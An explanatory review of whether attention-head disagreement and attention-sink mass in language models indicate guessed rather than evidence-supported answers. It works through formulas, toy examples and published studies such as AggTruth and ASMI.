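# Attention-head disagreement and attention sinks as signs of whether a language model's answer is supported or guessed

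## What are attention heads, attention sinks and supported answers?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, small units called attention heads work in parallel, each giving a weight to every token so far. These weights determine how much each token's content contributes to the next prediction. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can record the weights, and researchers have proposed two signs in them that an answer may be a guess. The first is head disagreement, where different heads at the same position put their weight on different tokens. The second involves the attention sink, a token that collects a large share of the weight although it carries little content. The sink is usually the first token in the text.

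Suppose a small model is asked when the fictional Harlow Street library opened. In one run, the prompt includes a passage that says "The Harlow Street library opened in 1974", and the model answers 1974. In another, the prompt has no passage, and the model answers 1968. If head disagreement is a good sign, many heads should converge on "1974" in the first run and scatter in the second. If sink attention is a good sign, the first token's share of the attention weight should be low in the first run and high in the second. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports a similar pattern of head disagreement, though in models that describe images. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) proposes something close to the second idea for text models,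 linking sinks to a shift away from the input and towards what the model learned in training.

Now suppose the model answers 1974 without the passage. It may have learned the date in training or guessed correctly. If it recalled the date, it is unclear what either sign should show, because the fact is stored in the model's parameters and has no position in the text for a head to weight.

### Tokens, layers and heads

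A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. The number of attention heads varies greatly between models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, count 32 layers and 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and 126 layers and 16,128 heads in Llama 3.1 405B. Each head has its own set of attention weights at every position, so any summary of where the model attends has to select among a thousand or more sets or average them.

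Inside one head, three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label to match against it, and the value is the content that the head passes on. For position i and an earlier token j, the head computes a score:

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

Here d is the length of the key vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights:

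a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / (exp s(i, 1) + exp s(i, 2) + … + exp s(i, i))

The weights from position i to all available tokens make up one attention row. "Available" means the token itself and everything before it, since a mask blocks later tokens. The head's output is the attention-weighted sum of the value vectors:

o(i) = a(i, 1) v(1) + a(i, 2) v(2) + … + a(i, i) v(i)

The layer joins the outputs of all its heads, multiplies the result by another learned matrix and adds the product to the vector already at that position. A token's contribution therefore depends on both its attention weight and its value vector. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.05 adds less than a weight of 0.1 on one of length 1, so an attention row alone doesn't reliably show what the head contributed.

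### Why a head must attend to something

Take a head whose queries match years, and two texts of four tokens each. Both start with the BOS token (for "beginning of sequence"), a marker that many models place before the text. One continues "Opened in 1974" and the other "Opened in spring". Let a year score 6, and let the other words score 0. The attention row at the last position then depends on the score of the BOS token:

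| Last token | BOS score | Weight on BOS | Weight on "Opened" | Weight on "in" | Weight on last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 3 | 0.05 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.95 |
| spring | 3 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| spring | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The head cannot ignore every token, because softmax weights always sum to one. Softmax also responds only to differences between scores, so subtracting 10 from all four scores in the bottom row leaves each weight at 0.25. If the head finds no year, it must either spread its weight over irrelevant words or put it on a token where it does little harm, which can be the BOS token. Suppose each value is a single number, 0.1 for the BOS token and 2 for each word. The output is then about 0.35 for the middle row and about 1.5 for the bottom row.

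Real heads can behave much like this toy one. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends mainly to the BOS token, whose value vector is the shortest in their example.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* and traced the effect to the sum-to-one rule. They also tested whether the meaning of the first tokens matters, and found that it made little difference. When Llama-2-13B could attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens of a long book, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens available as well lowered it to 5.40, and replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60.

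An attention sink receives a lot of attention but supplies little information, and *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this mismatch as its essential property. In the table's top row, "1974" receives 0.95 of the weight but is not a sink, because it holds what the head was matching. A sink doesn't have to be a BOS token. Barbero and colleagues trained models without a fixed BOS token and found that a sink still formed at the first position, and Su and colleagues list punctuation-like delimiters among the other places where sinks occur.

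Two quantities describe a sink, and they are easy to confuse. Sink mass is the share of one attention row that goes to the sink, 0.87 in the middle row above. The sink score is an average over rows. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, define it for a token k, in one head and a text of T tokens, as:

sink score(k) = (a(k, k) + a(k+1, k) + … + a(T, k)) / (T − k + 1)

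If the toy head gives the BOS token a score of 3 and every word a score of 0 at all four positions of the "spring" text, the BOS token receives weights of 1.00, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.87, and its sink score is 0.93. The first weight is always 1 because the first token can attend only to itself, which inflates the sink score in short texts.

The measured frequency of sinks depends heavily on the cutoff. Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink when the first token's score exceeds 0.3, and 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B qualify. Barbero and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.8 and different prompts on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, and got 46%. They also write that the BOS token draws almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B, but their table reports something slightly different, that 78% of the model's heads give the BOS token an average weight above 0.8. By any of these measures, heavy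 sink attention is normal in a large model. It occurs on answers of every quality, so a warning sign would have to be a departure from this high baseline.

The constraint does not apply to some models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head in those two models has a learned extra term in the softmax denominator, which lets the head attend to no token at all. Adding a term of about 20 to the denominator for the bottom row of the table would leave the four tokens with a total weight of 0.17. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) hypothesizes that the gpt-oss models still rely on the BOS token because the extra term has no value vector. Either way, sink mass measured on such a model excludes the weight absorbed by the extra term, so it is not directly comparable with sink mass in a Llama model.

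### Correct, confident and supported

Much of this research is about "hallucination", a word that covers several failures. Binkowski and colleagues use it for output that is factually wrong and for output that the input does not support. Correctness, confidence and support are separate properties. An answer is correct if it matches the facts, or in practice a reference answer. It is confident if the model gives it a high probability. It is supported if it depends on evidence in the prompt or on a fact that the model has learned. A guess is an answer without such support, though it may still be correct.

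| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The passage gives 1974 for the library, and the model answers 1974 on the strength of it. | The passage misprints the year as 1947, and the model repeats 1947. |
| Guessed | The question is whether Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie has more members. The model has no information on either band and happens to pick the larger. | The model, equally uninformed, picks the smaller band. |

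The question about the bands comes from *Sufficient Context* by Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who sorted questions by whether the accompanying text had enough information to answer them. When it did not, leading models of 2024 still answered correctly 35–62% of the time. Joren and colleagues think facts learned in training explain most of these correct answers. The rest include lucky guesses on yes/no questions, correct readings of ambiguous questions and some labelling errors.

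Confidence is also distinct from the other two. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, first identified questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly. They then put the same questions in differently worded prompts and found wrong answers that the model had assigned high probability. Low confidence is therefore an unreliable sign of missing knowledge, since a model can assign high probability to an answer without drawing on the knowledge it has.

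In principle, a fairly clean test of whether the prompt supports an answer is to change the evidence and check whether the answer changes to match. If the passage is changed from 1974 to 1981 and the model still answers 1974, the answer did not rest on the passage. Joren and colleagues use a weaker label, which records whether the text contains enough information for a plausible answer. A model can be given such a text and still answer from memory.

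Support from learned knowledge is harder to establish, because researchers can't simply delete one fact from a model's parameters and ask again. A single right answer is poor evidence of such support. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) describes six frontier models that answered questions about documents they hadn't seen, with instructions to guess when unsure. They were right more than half the time on yes/no and two-option questions, so they must have recalled some of the answers, but the individual answers don't show which were recalled and which were guessed. *Inside-Out* (2025) uses a stricter standard: a model knows the answer to a question to the degree that it scores every correct answer above every plausible wrong one, however the question is phrased.

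A model can also hold a fact and fail to use it. In an example from *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024), a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state, though it also gives the right answer, Olympia, a high probability. "Seattle" belongs in the lower right cell of the table because support was available but the answer did not depend on it. Memorised falsehoods are harder to classify because the answer does depend on something the model learned, but what it learned is false. Simhi and colleagues classify them as uninformed guesses, which seems the least bad choice.

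### Probes, AUROC and calibration

Most of the evidence on attention signals comes from probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal quantities as input and predict a label. SinkProbe, by Binkowski and colleagues, is typical. They record the attention rows while a model answers, compute the sink scores in every head, keep the few highest from each and join them into one list. A logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of these scores into a probability that the answer is wrong. They train it on four fifths of the examples, test it on the remaining fifth, and rotate until every fifth has served as the test set.

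The labels come from another language model that compares each answer with a reference, plus some manual checks. They show whether an answer is correct (the columns of the two-by-two table) but not whether it is supported (the rows). A lucky guess therefore counts as a success, and a faithful copy of a misprint counts as a hallucination. High accuracy in predicting these labels is evidence that a method detects correctness, but it is evidence that the method detects support only to the extent that the two coincide in the test questions.

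A probe that predicts correctness well may be detecting a property of the question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models' hidden states for questions, not their attention rows, to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Probes that used a different model's hidden states did about as well overall, probably because models tend to fail on the same questions. When Ashuach and colleagues kept only the questions on which models disagreed, probes that used the model's own hidden states did better on factual questions but not on mathematics.

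The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that its score ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one. If two wrong answers have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and three right answers have 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.5 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair counts as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

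AUROC does not depend on how common wrong answers are, but the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong does. For example, a detector might flag 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 80% of the flagged answers are wrong. If only 5% of all answers are wrong, about 17% of the flagged answers are.

AUROC also does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If a score is calibrated, about 30% of the answers given a 30% risk of error are wrong. Dividing the five risk scores above by ten does not change their order, so their AUROC stays the same. But the average predicted risk of error is then about 5%, while two of the five answers (40%) are wrong.

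## Do heads disagree more about where to look when a model guesses?

Two studies come close to testing whether heads disagree more when a model guesses, as in the Harlow Street example, but their results conflict. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* links greater disagreement to less certain predictions in a model that describes images. *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) found that heads in text models mostly disagreed less when the model was hallucinating than when it was faithful to its source. The results may conflict partly because the studies measure disagreement differently.

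### Measuring disagreement between heads

Take H heads in the same layer, each with an attention row from the same position. Entropy measures how widely a row p spreads its weight over n tokens:

entropy(p) = −(p(1) log p(1) + p(2) log p(2) + … + p(n) log p(n))

It is 0 when one token has all the weight and log n when every token has the same weight. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Head disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the H rows, with every head counting equally:

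D = entropy of the mean row − mean of the H separate entropies

The subtraction matters because a mean row can be spread out either because the heads attend to different tokens or because each head spreads its own weight. If one head puts all its weight on token A and another puts all of it on token B, the mean row is an even split and D is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If both heads divide their weight evenly between A and B, the mean row is the same, but the heads agree and D is 0. The largest possible D for H heads is log H, which is 3.47 nats for 32 heads. D also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) of each head's row from the mean row.

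Some detectors with similar names do not compare heads with one another, so their results are not evidence about head disagreement. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses the spread of attention within each head, and *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) uses the divergence of attention from a uniform distribution.

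A simpler way to compare two heads is cosine distance, which treats their attention rows as vectors and is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction. Averaging it over all pairs of heads gives one number per layer. Another simple measure is how often two heads give their largest weight to the same token. This count is easy to interpret but ignores most of each row, so if nearly every head in a model gives its largest weight to the BOS token, the heads agree almost perfectly by this measure, wherever the rest of their attention goes.

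### Separating the sink from the content tokens

The BOS token distorts the other measures too. Suppose head h has sink mass s(h) and divides the remainder among the content tokens in proportions c(h), which sum to one. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, build on an exact identity for the entropy of such a row:

entropy(row h) = b(s(h)) + (1 − s(h)) × entropy(c(h))

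Here b(s) = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s) is the entropy of the split between the sink and everything else. The identity also holds for the mean row, which has sink mass m and content proportions C. Since C comes from averaging the actual attention weights, each head affects it in proportion to its content mass, 1 − s(h).

Subtracting the mean of the separate entropies from the entropy of the mean row splits head disagreement into two parts:

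D = [b(m) − mean of b(s(h))] + (1 − m) × [entropy(C) − weighted mean of entropy(c(h))]

The weight of head h in the last term is its content mass divided by the total content mass across all heads. The left-hand bracket measures disagreement about how much attention the sink gets, and the right-hand bracket measures disagreement about the content tokens. The factor 1 − m shrinks the right-hand bracket as the sink takes more attention. A head with a sink mass of 0.99 has a tenth of the weight in that bracket that a head with a sink mass of 0.90 has.

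Two pairs of heads, attending to the BOS token and two content tokens A and B, show how much this matters:

| | One head (BOS, A, B) | Other head (BOS, A, B) | D with sink | D without sink | Cosine distance with sink | Cosine distance without sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sink mass, opposite content | (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | (0.90, 0.01, 0.09) | 0.037 | 0.368 | 0.008 | 0.780 |
| Different sink mass, same content | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.10, 0.45, 0.45) | 0.368 | 0 | 0.768 | 0 |

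In the upper pair, both heads have a sink mass of 0.90, so they agree about the sink. Their content proportions are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each with an entropy of 0.325. The average of the two is an even split, with an entropy of 0.693. The difference is 0.368, but the heads put only a tenth of their attention on content, which reduces the difference to 0.037. In the lower pair, both heads divide their content attention evenly, and the whole 0.368 comes from the gap between sink masses of 0.90 and 0.10.

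With the sink included, the upper pair appears to nearly agree and the lower pair appears to strongly disagree. Dropping the sink and rescaling the remaining attention to sum to one reverses both conclusions. Rescaling also makes a head with 0.1% of its attention on content count as much as a head with 90%.

Large sinks are common enough to make this a practical problem. Papamichalis and Ruane prove that when two heads each have a sink mass of at least 0.8, their Jensen–Shannon divergence is below 0.14 nats and their cosine similarity is above 0.94. They measured an average sink mass of 0.84 in Llama-3.2-1B. Differences between heads in such a model fall within a narrow range, where a small change in the sink can outweigh a large change in what the heads attend to in the text.

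They then measured how often leaving out the sink reverses a comparison between heads in ten trained models: nine language models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen and Llama families, and one image classifier. For the language models, they ran 2,000 text sequences and averaged each head's attention rows into one typical row. They drew 50,000 sets of three heads and checked which of two heads was more similar to the third, once with the sink and once without it. Depending on the model and the measure, 31–47% of the answers changed for the language models, and as little as 17% for the image classifier. If the answers with and without the sink were unrelated, 50% would change.

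These figures come from rows averaged over many texts and positions. They do not show how often the choice of how to treat the sink would reverse a comparison between a guessed answer and a supported one, and Papamichalis and Ruane did not test correctness. But the figures do make any result on head disagreement hard to interpret when the treatment of the sink is not reported.

Whether it helps to drop the sink seems to depend on the model. In another experiment, Papamichalis and Ruane removed the 20% of heads that looked most redundant, using Jensen–Shannon divergence to judge similarity. On Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose from 15.3 to 2,094 when they kept the sink in the comparison, but only to 70.5 when they dropped it. On GPT-2, perplexity rose less with the sink (from 43.5 to 74.5) than without it (to 106.3). The part of the disagreement that matters for the output therefore seems to differ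 between models, which is a good reason to report both parts.

### The case for treating heads as an ensemble

Head disagreement has the same formula as a standard measure of uncertainty for an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. If the networks make different predictions for an input, the training data probably did not determine what to predict there. The usual measure is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. It estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge rather than noise in the data.

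Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that a single large network may contain something like an ensemble. The parts of a wide network would differ, but the network would average over them, so its output would hide the differences. When Kirsch grouped 24 image classifiers into larger and larger ensembles, the ensembles disagreed less with one another. Wider networks for recognising handwritten digits also disagreed less with one another, while their accuracy stayed stable. He then recovered some of the lost uncertainty by splitting large vision models into sub-models and comparing those.

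If attention heads behave like these hidden members, their disagreement could help identify guesses that the output probabilities miss. For example, a model might give "1968" a high probability even though its heads were drawing on unrelated parts of the prompt. But this goes far beyond the evidence for the hypothesis, since Kirsch's experiments used small networks and vision models. He also notes that other explanations could account for the patterns he found.

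Heads also differ from the members of an ensemble in ways that weaken the argument. Each member of an ensemble learns the whole task independently and predicts an answer. Heads train together, and an attention row is a set of weights over positions, not a prediction. Suppose the passage about the library mentions 1974 twice. Two heads that attend to different mentions disagree completely by the formula, yet they may pass on the same year. If they attend to the same mention, the formula counts them as agreeing completely, but they may pass on different information because their value matrices differ.

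D also depends on which heads are included. Kirsch uses a chain rule to split the disagreement in a large ensemble into disagreement between its groups and disagreement within them. Applied to heads from all layers, this rule makes D the sum of the disagreement between the layers' mean rows and the average disagreement within each layer, assuming every layer has the same number of heads. Early and late layers can routinely attend to different tokens, so pooling all heads may add a large component that is mostly unrelated to any particular answer.

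### Heads with different jobs

A more basic objection is that heads should attend to different tokens even when the model knows the answer, because they do different things. *HydraHead* (2026) compared the outputs of heads in Qwen3-1.7B. In most layers, at least one pair of heads had nearly orthogonal output vectors, meaning that the two had almost no direction in common. The study also translated the output of each of the 16 heads in a mid-to-late layer into the next token it favoured, and found many different tokens. These comparisons concern what the heads output, not where they attend, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that heads all do the same job.

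A study of spatial reasoning gives an example of this division of labour. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models written descriptions of an observer who turns left or right in a room and sees an object after each turn. The model had to name the object in view after the last turn, or answer "unknown" if the observer had never faced that way. To find which heads affected the answer, they ran each problem again with the last turn reversed, copied one head's activity from that run into the original, and measured how far the answer shifted.

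Yang and colleagues found that only a few heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B had much effect. One head in layer 22 attended to all the candidate answers. A head in layer 26 attended mainly to the answer the model would give, which was "plant" in their example. A head in layer 27 then attended strongly to the word "unknown", although the model still answered "plant". When they disabled this last head, the share of "unknown" answers across the dataset fell from 65.78% to 40.73%.

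That is a change in how often the model answers cautiously, and it does not show whether the model became more accurate. Still, it is good evidence that the head pushes the model towards "unknown". The head seems to respond to the word's meaning, because it lost its special attention when the instructions replaced "unknown" with an unrelated word and regained it when they used the Chinese for "don't know". Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment training produced this caution, which is plausible but untested.

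A formula that compared these three heads would show a lot of disagreement, mostly because the heads have different roles. The head in layer 27 may well carry information about uncertainty, but reading it directly would be more informative than mixing its row with all the others. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) reports a similar problem with a different statistic, which differs between correct and incorrect answers in a small number of heads. Averaging over all heads in a layer largely hides that difference.

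Specialisation can even make disagreement rise when the prompt contains evidence for the answer. Suppose eight heads each put 0.9 of their weight on the BOS token and 0.1 on the same content token, so their disagreement, D, is 0. If a supporting passage is added that contains what two of the heads were matching, those two might switch to 0.1 on the BOS token and 0.9 on the content token. The mean sink mass then falls to 0.7, and D rises to 0.29 nats. All of the increase is disagreement about the sink, and it is caused by the added evidence.

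The objection therefore rules out any universal threshold above which heads disagree "too much". Disagreement could still differ consistently between guesses and supported answers if we compare the same heads in the same model. But we need experiments to tell whether it is higher or lower for guesses, since there are reasonable arguments for both.

### Direct tests of head disagreement

*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* mainly studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that writes text about images. At each step in a description, the study rescaled each head's weights on the image to sum to one, then computed the heads' average Kullback–Leibler divergence from their mean. This is the D of the formula above, restricted to image tokens, so neither a sink in the text nor the total attention to the image affects it. The study averaged the result over layers,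 grouped the descriptions' tokens by level of disagreement, and compared the groups.

Tokens with more disagreement tended to have higher output entropy, which means that the model spread its probability over more possible next tokens. The correlation was statistically significant and held both for tokens that named real objects and for those that named hallucinated ones. This gives some support to the ensemble argument, though output entropy measures how confident the model is, not whether it is correct.

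The same study compared real with hallucinated tokens using a different measure, the entropy of the heads' average attention weights on the image. This entropy was significantly higher for hallucinated tokens. As the formula for D shows, the average can be spread out because heads attend to different places or because each head spreads its own attention widely. The total attention to the image also affects the result, because the study did not rescale the weights in this case. The comparison is therefore consistent with more disagreement during hallucination but cannot establish it. Position may also contribute, since hallucinated objects clustered towards the end of long descriptions, where attention to the image had declined.

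The test by Matys and colleagues is closer to the question about text models. They gave four models a passage and asked them to answer a question about it or summarize it, using about 2,400 questions and 2,000 news articles. GPT-4o marked which tokens of each response were hallucinated, and on 75 samples its labels agreed fairly well with a human expert's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The labels record whether a response is faithful to the passage, which is closer to whether it is supported than a comparison with a reference answer would be. But they don't show whether the model relied on the passage when it made a faithful statement.

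Matys and colleagues computed two measures of disagreement over the passage for windows of eight tokens: each head's average cosine similarity to the other heads in its layer, and the Jensen–Shannon distance between each head's weights and the layer's mean. Contrary to the library example, they expected cosine similarity to rise in unreliable text, with heads becoming more alike because the model had no clear focal point.

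In most of the models and datasets, the average Jensen–Shannon distance was significantly higher for faithful text than for hallucinated text, and in some datasets this was true of almost every head. The statistical significance is probably overstated, because a standard t-test treats observations as independent and neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, but the consistency across heads is harder to dismiss.

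However, Matys and colleagues deliberately did not rescale the weights on the passage to sum to one. They added a single extra value for all the attention that went elsewhere, including to the sink. Total attention to the passage was also mostly higher for faithful text, and this alone can raise the distance. For example, if the two heads in the upper pair of the table of examples each put 0.3 of their weight on content instead of 0.1, divided in the same proportions, D triples from 0.037 to 0.110.

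The performance of the detectors also suggests that the amount of attention may explain much of the result. Matys and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each measure and compared it with one trained on the plain sum of attention to the passage. The table gives the AUROC when they trained a detector on one task and tested it on the other:

| Model | Trained on → tested on | Cosine similarity | Jensen–Shannon distance | Sum of attention |
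|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Questions → summaries | 0.713 | 0.721 | 0.710 |
| Llama-2-7B | Summaries → questions | 0.684 | 0.609 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Questions → summaries | 0.687 | 0.722 | 0.700 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Summaries → questions | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.850 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Questions → summaries | 0.578 | 0.647 | 0.619 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Summaries → questions | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.632 |
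| Gemma-2-9B | Questions → summaries | 0.591 | 0.593 | 0.606 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Summaries → questions | 0.637 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The summaries are of CNN/Daily Mail articles, and the questions come from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The three averages are 0.670, 0.676 and 0.675, so measuring disagreement gave almost no advantage over adding up the attention to the passage. The scores in all three columns are somewhat inflated, because they come from whichever of several ways to select heads did best on the test sets.

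The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. One removed the total amount of attention from its measure and compared disagreement with the model's confidence, while the other kept the amount in and compared disagreement with faithfulness, using a different kind of model. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) gives another reason to expect mixed results. In vision-language models, it found no attention feature that pointed the same way across heads, models, tasks and layers, and the direction for attention to the image reversed between two test sets.

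No published test seems to compute D at the answer position of a text model, separate the sink part from the content part, and compare guessed answers with supported ones. A researcher could do this with only standard tools, by changing the passage to find out which answers depend on it and then comparing both parts of D in the same heads. Until someone does, the claim that heads disagree more about where to look when a text model guesses is a hypothesis with little direct support.

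### Disabling heads and watching the prediction

Attention rows show where a head attends, but not what it contributes. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) avoids this weakness with a method called Attention-Subnetwork Mutual Information (ASMI), which disables some heads and checks whether the prediction changes. The idea is that many heads carry overlapping information, so a well-supported prediction should stay the same when a few are disabled, while a fragile one may depend on a single path.

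The model first writes its answer in the normal way. Kim and colleagues then pick one layer, about 60% of the way up the model, and make 40 passes over the finished answer. In each pass, every head in that layer has a 15% chance of having its output set to zero. The attention rows in that layer stay as they were, and only the heads' contributions disappear. Each pass yields a probability distribution over the next token at every position in the answer, and the score for a position is:

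MI = entropy of the mean prediction − mean entropy of the 40 predictions

This is the formula for D with predictions in place of attention rows. Suppose three quarters of the passes give "1974" a probability of 0.9 and "1968" a probability of 0.1, and the rest give the reverse. The score is 0.29 nats. If every pass gave each year 0.5, the score would be 0, even though the model would be very unsure. The method therefore detects predictions that change when heads are removed, but misses uncertainty that is the same in every pass.

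The main version, Sem-ASMI, reduces the score when the competing tokens are similar, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", and averages the result over the answer. It needs no training and no extra sampled answers, but the 40 passes take about 16 times as much computation as one ordinary scoring pass on the two Qwen models.

Kim and colleagues tested four models on three datasets in which the prompt contains a passage (CoQA, SQuAD and BabiQA) and one in which it does not (TriviaQA). An automatic measure called AlignScore rated the answers. Their main statistic is the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how well a score picks out the worst answers to discard. It is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Each cell below gives Sem-ASMI first and then the model's own probability for its answer, which costs nothing extra to obtain:

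| Model | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA (no passage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.52 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.32 | 0.66 / 0.48 | 0.66 / 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.66 / 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.69 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.58 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.83 / 0.65 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.78 / 0.78 |

With a passage, Sem-ASMI has a higher value than answer probability in ten of twelve cases, though several of the gaps are within the margin of error. Without a passage, it never does better. Answer probability is also a weak baseline on some datasets. On SQuAD, even the best version of ASMI was significantly worse than the best competing method in three of the four models. The result for Llama-2-7B on BabiQA is poor because disabling heads barely changed that model's predictions, whether they were right or wrong.

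Kim and colleagues predicted that disabling heads would reveal more when the answer comes from a passage, because heads move information from the passage to the answer, whereas recall from training depends heavily on the feed-forward layers. To check that the contrast between the two kinds of question was not just a difference between datasets, they removed the passages from SQuAD. Sem-ASMI scored 0.034 below the answer probability with the passage and 0.054 below it without the passage. Only the larger gap was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, so this is weak evidence that removing the passage widened the gap.

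The score also seems to contain a little information that the output probabilities lack. Kim and colleagues isolated the part of Sem-ASMI that answer probability and output entropy could not account for, and tested whether it still predicted errors. On BabiQA, its AUROC was 0.59 for Qwen3-4B and 0.60 for Qwen3-8B. On CoQA, it was 0.55 for Qwen3-4B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B, and the latter was indistinguishable from chance. On SQuAD, it was 0.55 for Qwen3-4B with one random set of masks and 0.50 with another. On TriviaQA, it was at chance for both models.

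The score helps mostly with answers that the model gives with high probability. In the more confident half of Qwen3-4B's BabiQA answers, 16.0% were wrong. When Kim and colleagues discarded the more fragile half of these confident answers, the error rate fell to 5.6%, compared with 9.2% when they used output entropy to choose which to discard. In some of the confident errors, most passes repeated the wrong location, "bedroom", while a minority produced the right one, "garden". Adding the score to an error predictor that covered all answers did not improve the predictor.

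These results don't show that a fragile answer is a guess. In a follow-up experiment, Kim and colleagues disabled the most important heads for individual tokens. When they disabled two or more, the predictions with high scores changed most often on TriviaQA, where the score added nothing to the model's own probabilities. An answer recalled from training can depend on a few heads and still be right. The same could be true of an answer from a passage, if a single head copies "1974" from the text.

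## Why does attention go to the sink token, and could that mean missing evidence?

The idea that high sink attention is a sign of guessing assumes that heads attend to the sink when no other token is relevant to their function. This is probably true of many heads. But sinks may have other uses, and a head can lack relevant tokens for reasons unrelated to the answer.

### Sinks as a way to do nothing

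On the no-op account, a head attends to the sink so that it adds almost nothing at the current position. Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its weight on the BOS token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.05 on words whose value vectors have length at most 2. Its output then has length at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.195. If the vector already at the current position has length 10, the head changes it by at most about 2%, ignoring the layer's output matrix. If the head instead puts 0.95 of its weight on a date whose value vector has length 2, its output has length at least 1.8.

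In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) took the attention weight that a head in Mistral-7B places on the sink token and spread it evenly over the 64 most recent tokens. At the two layers he tested, this did more damage than setting the head's output to zero. This is good evidence for the no-op account, at least in those layers, because it suggests that adding irrelevant content is worse than adding nothing.

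In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) turned the account into a task simple enough for a proof. Each text starts with a BOS token that has no content, and one later token is marked as the trigger. At the trigger, the model has to output the average content of all the tokens so far except BOS. At every other token, it has to output zero. For example, if each token's content is one number, a text might be BOS, 2, 5, 8, 3, with the trigger on the 8. The correct outputs are then 0, 0, 0, 5 and 0.

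For models with a single softmax attention layer, Ran-Milo proved that low error on the task requires a sink. For any ε > 0, a model with a low enough worst-case error must put at least 1 − ε of its attention weight on the BOS token at every position except the trigger, in all but a small fraction of texts. If the model puts substantial weight on an ordinary token where the output should be zero, that token's value vector must be close to zero, or the output will be too far from zero. But the model must use the value vectors of ordinary tokens to compute the average at the trigger. If they were close to zero, texts with different averages would get nearly the same output. The weight must therefore go to the BOS token, the only token whose value vector can be near zero without increasing the error.

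The theorem for deeper models is weaker, guaranteeing a strong sink only in at least one layer, at one or more positions other than the trigger. Ran-Milo also trained small models on 16-token texts, and their behaviour matched the proofs. The single-layer model put nearly all its weight on the BOS token at every position except the trigger. In a model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer put almost no weight on the BOS token, while others had strong sinks.

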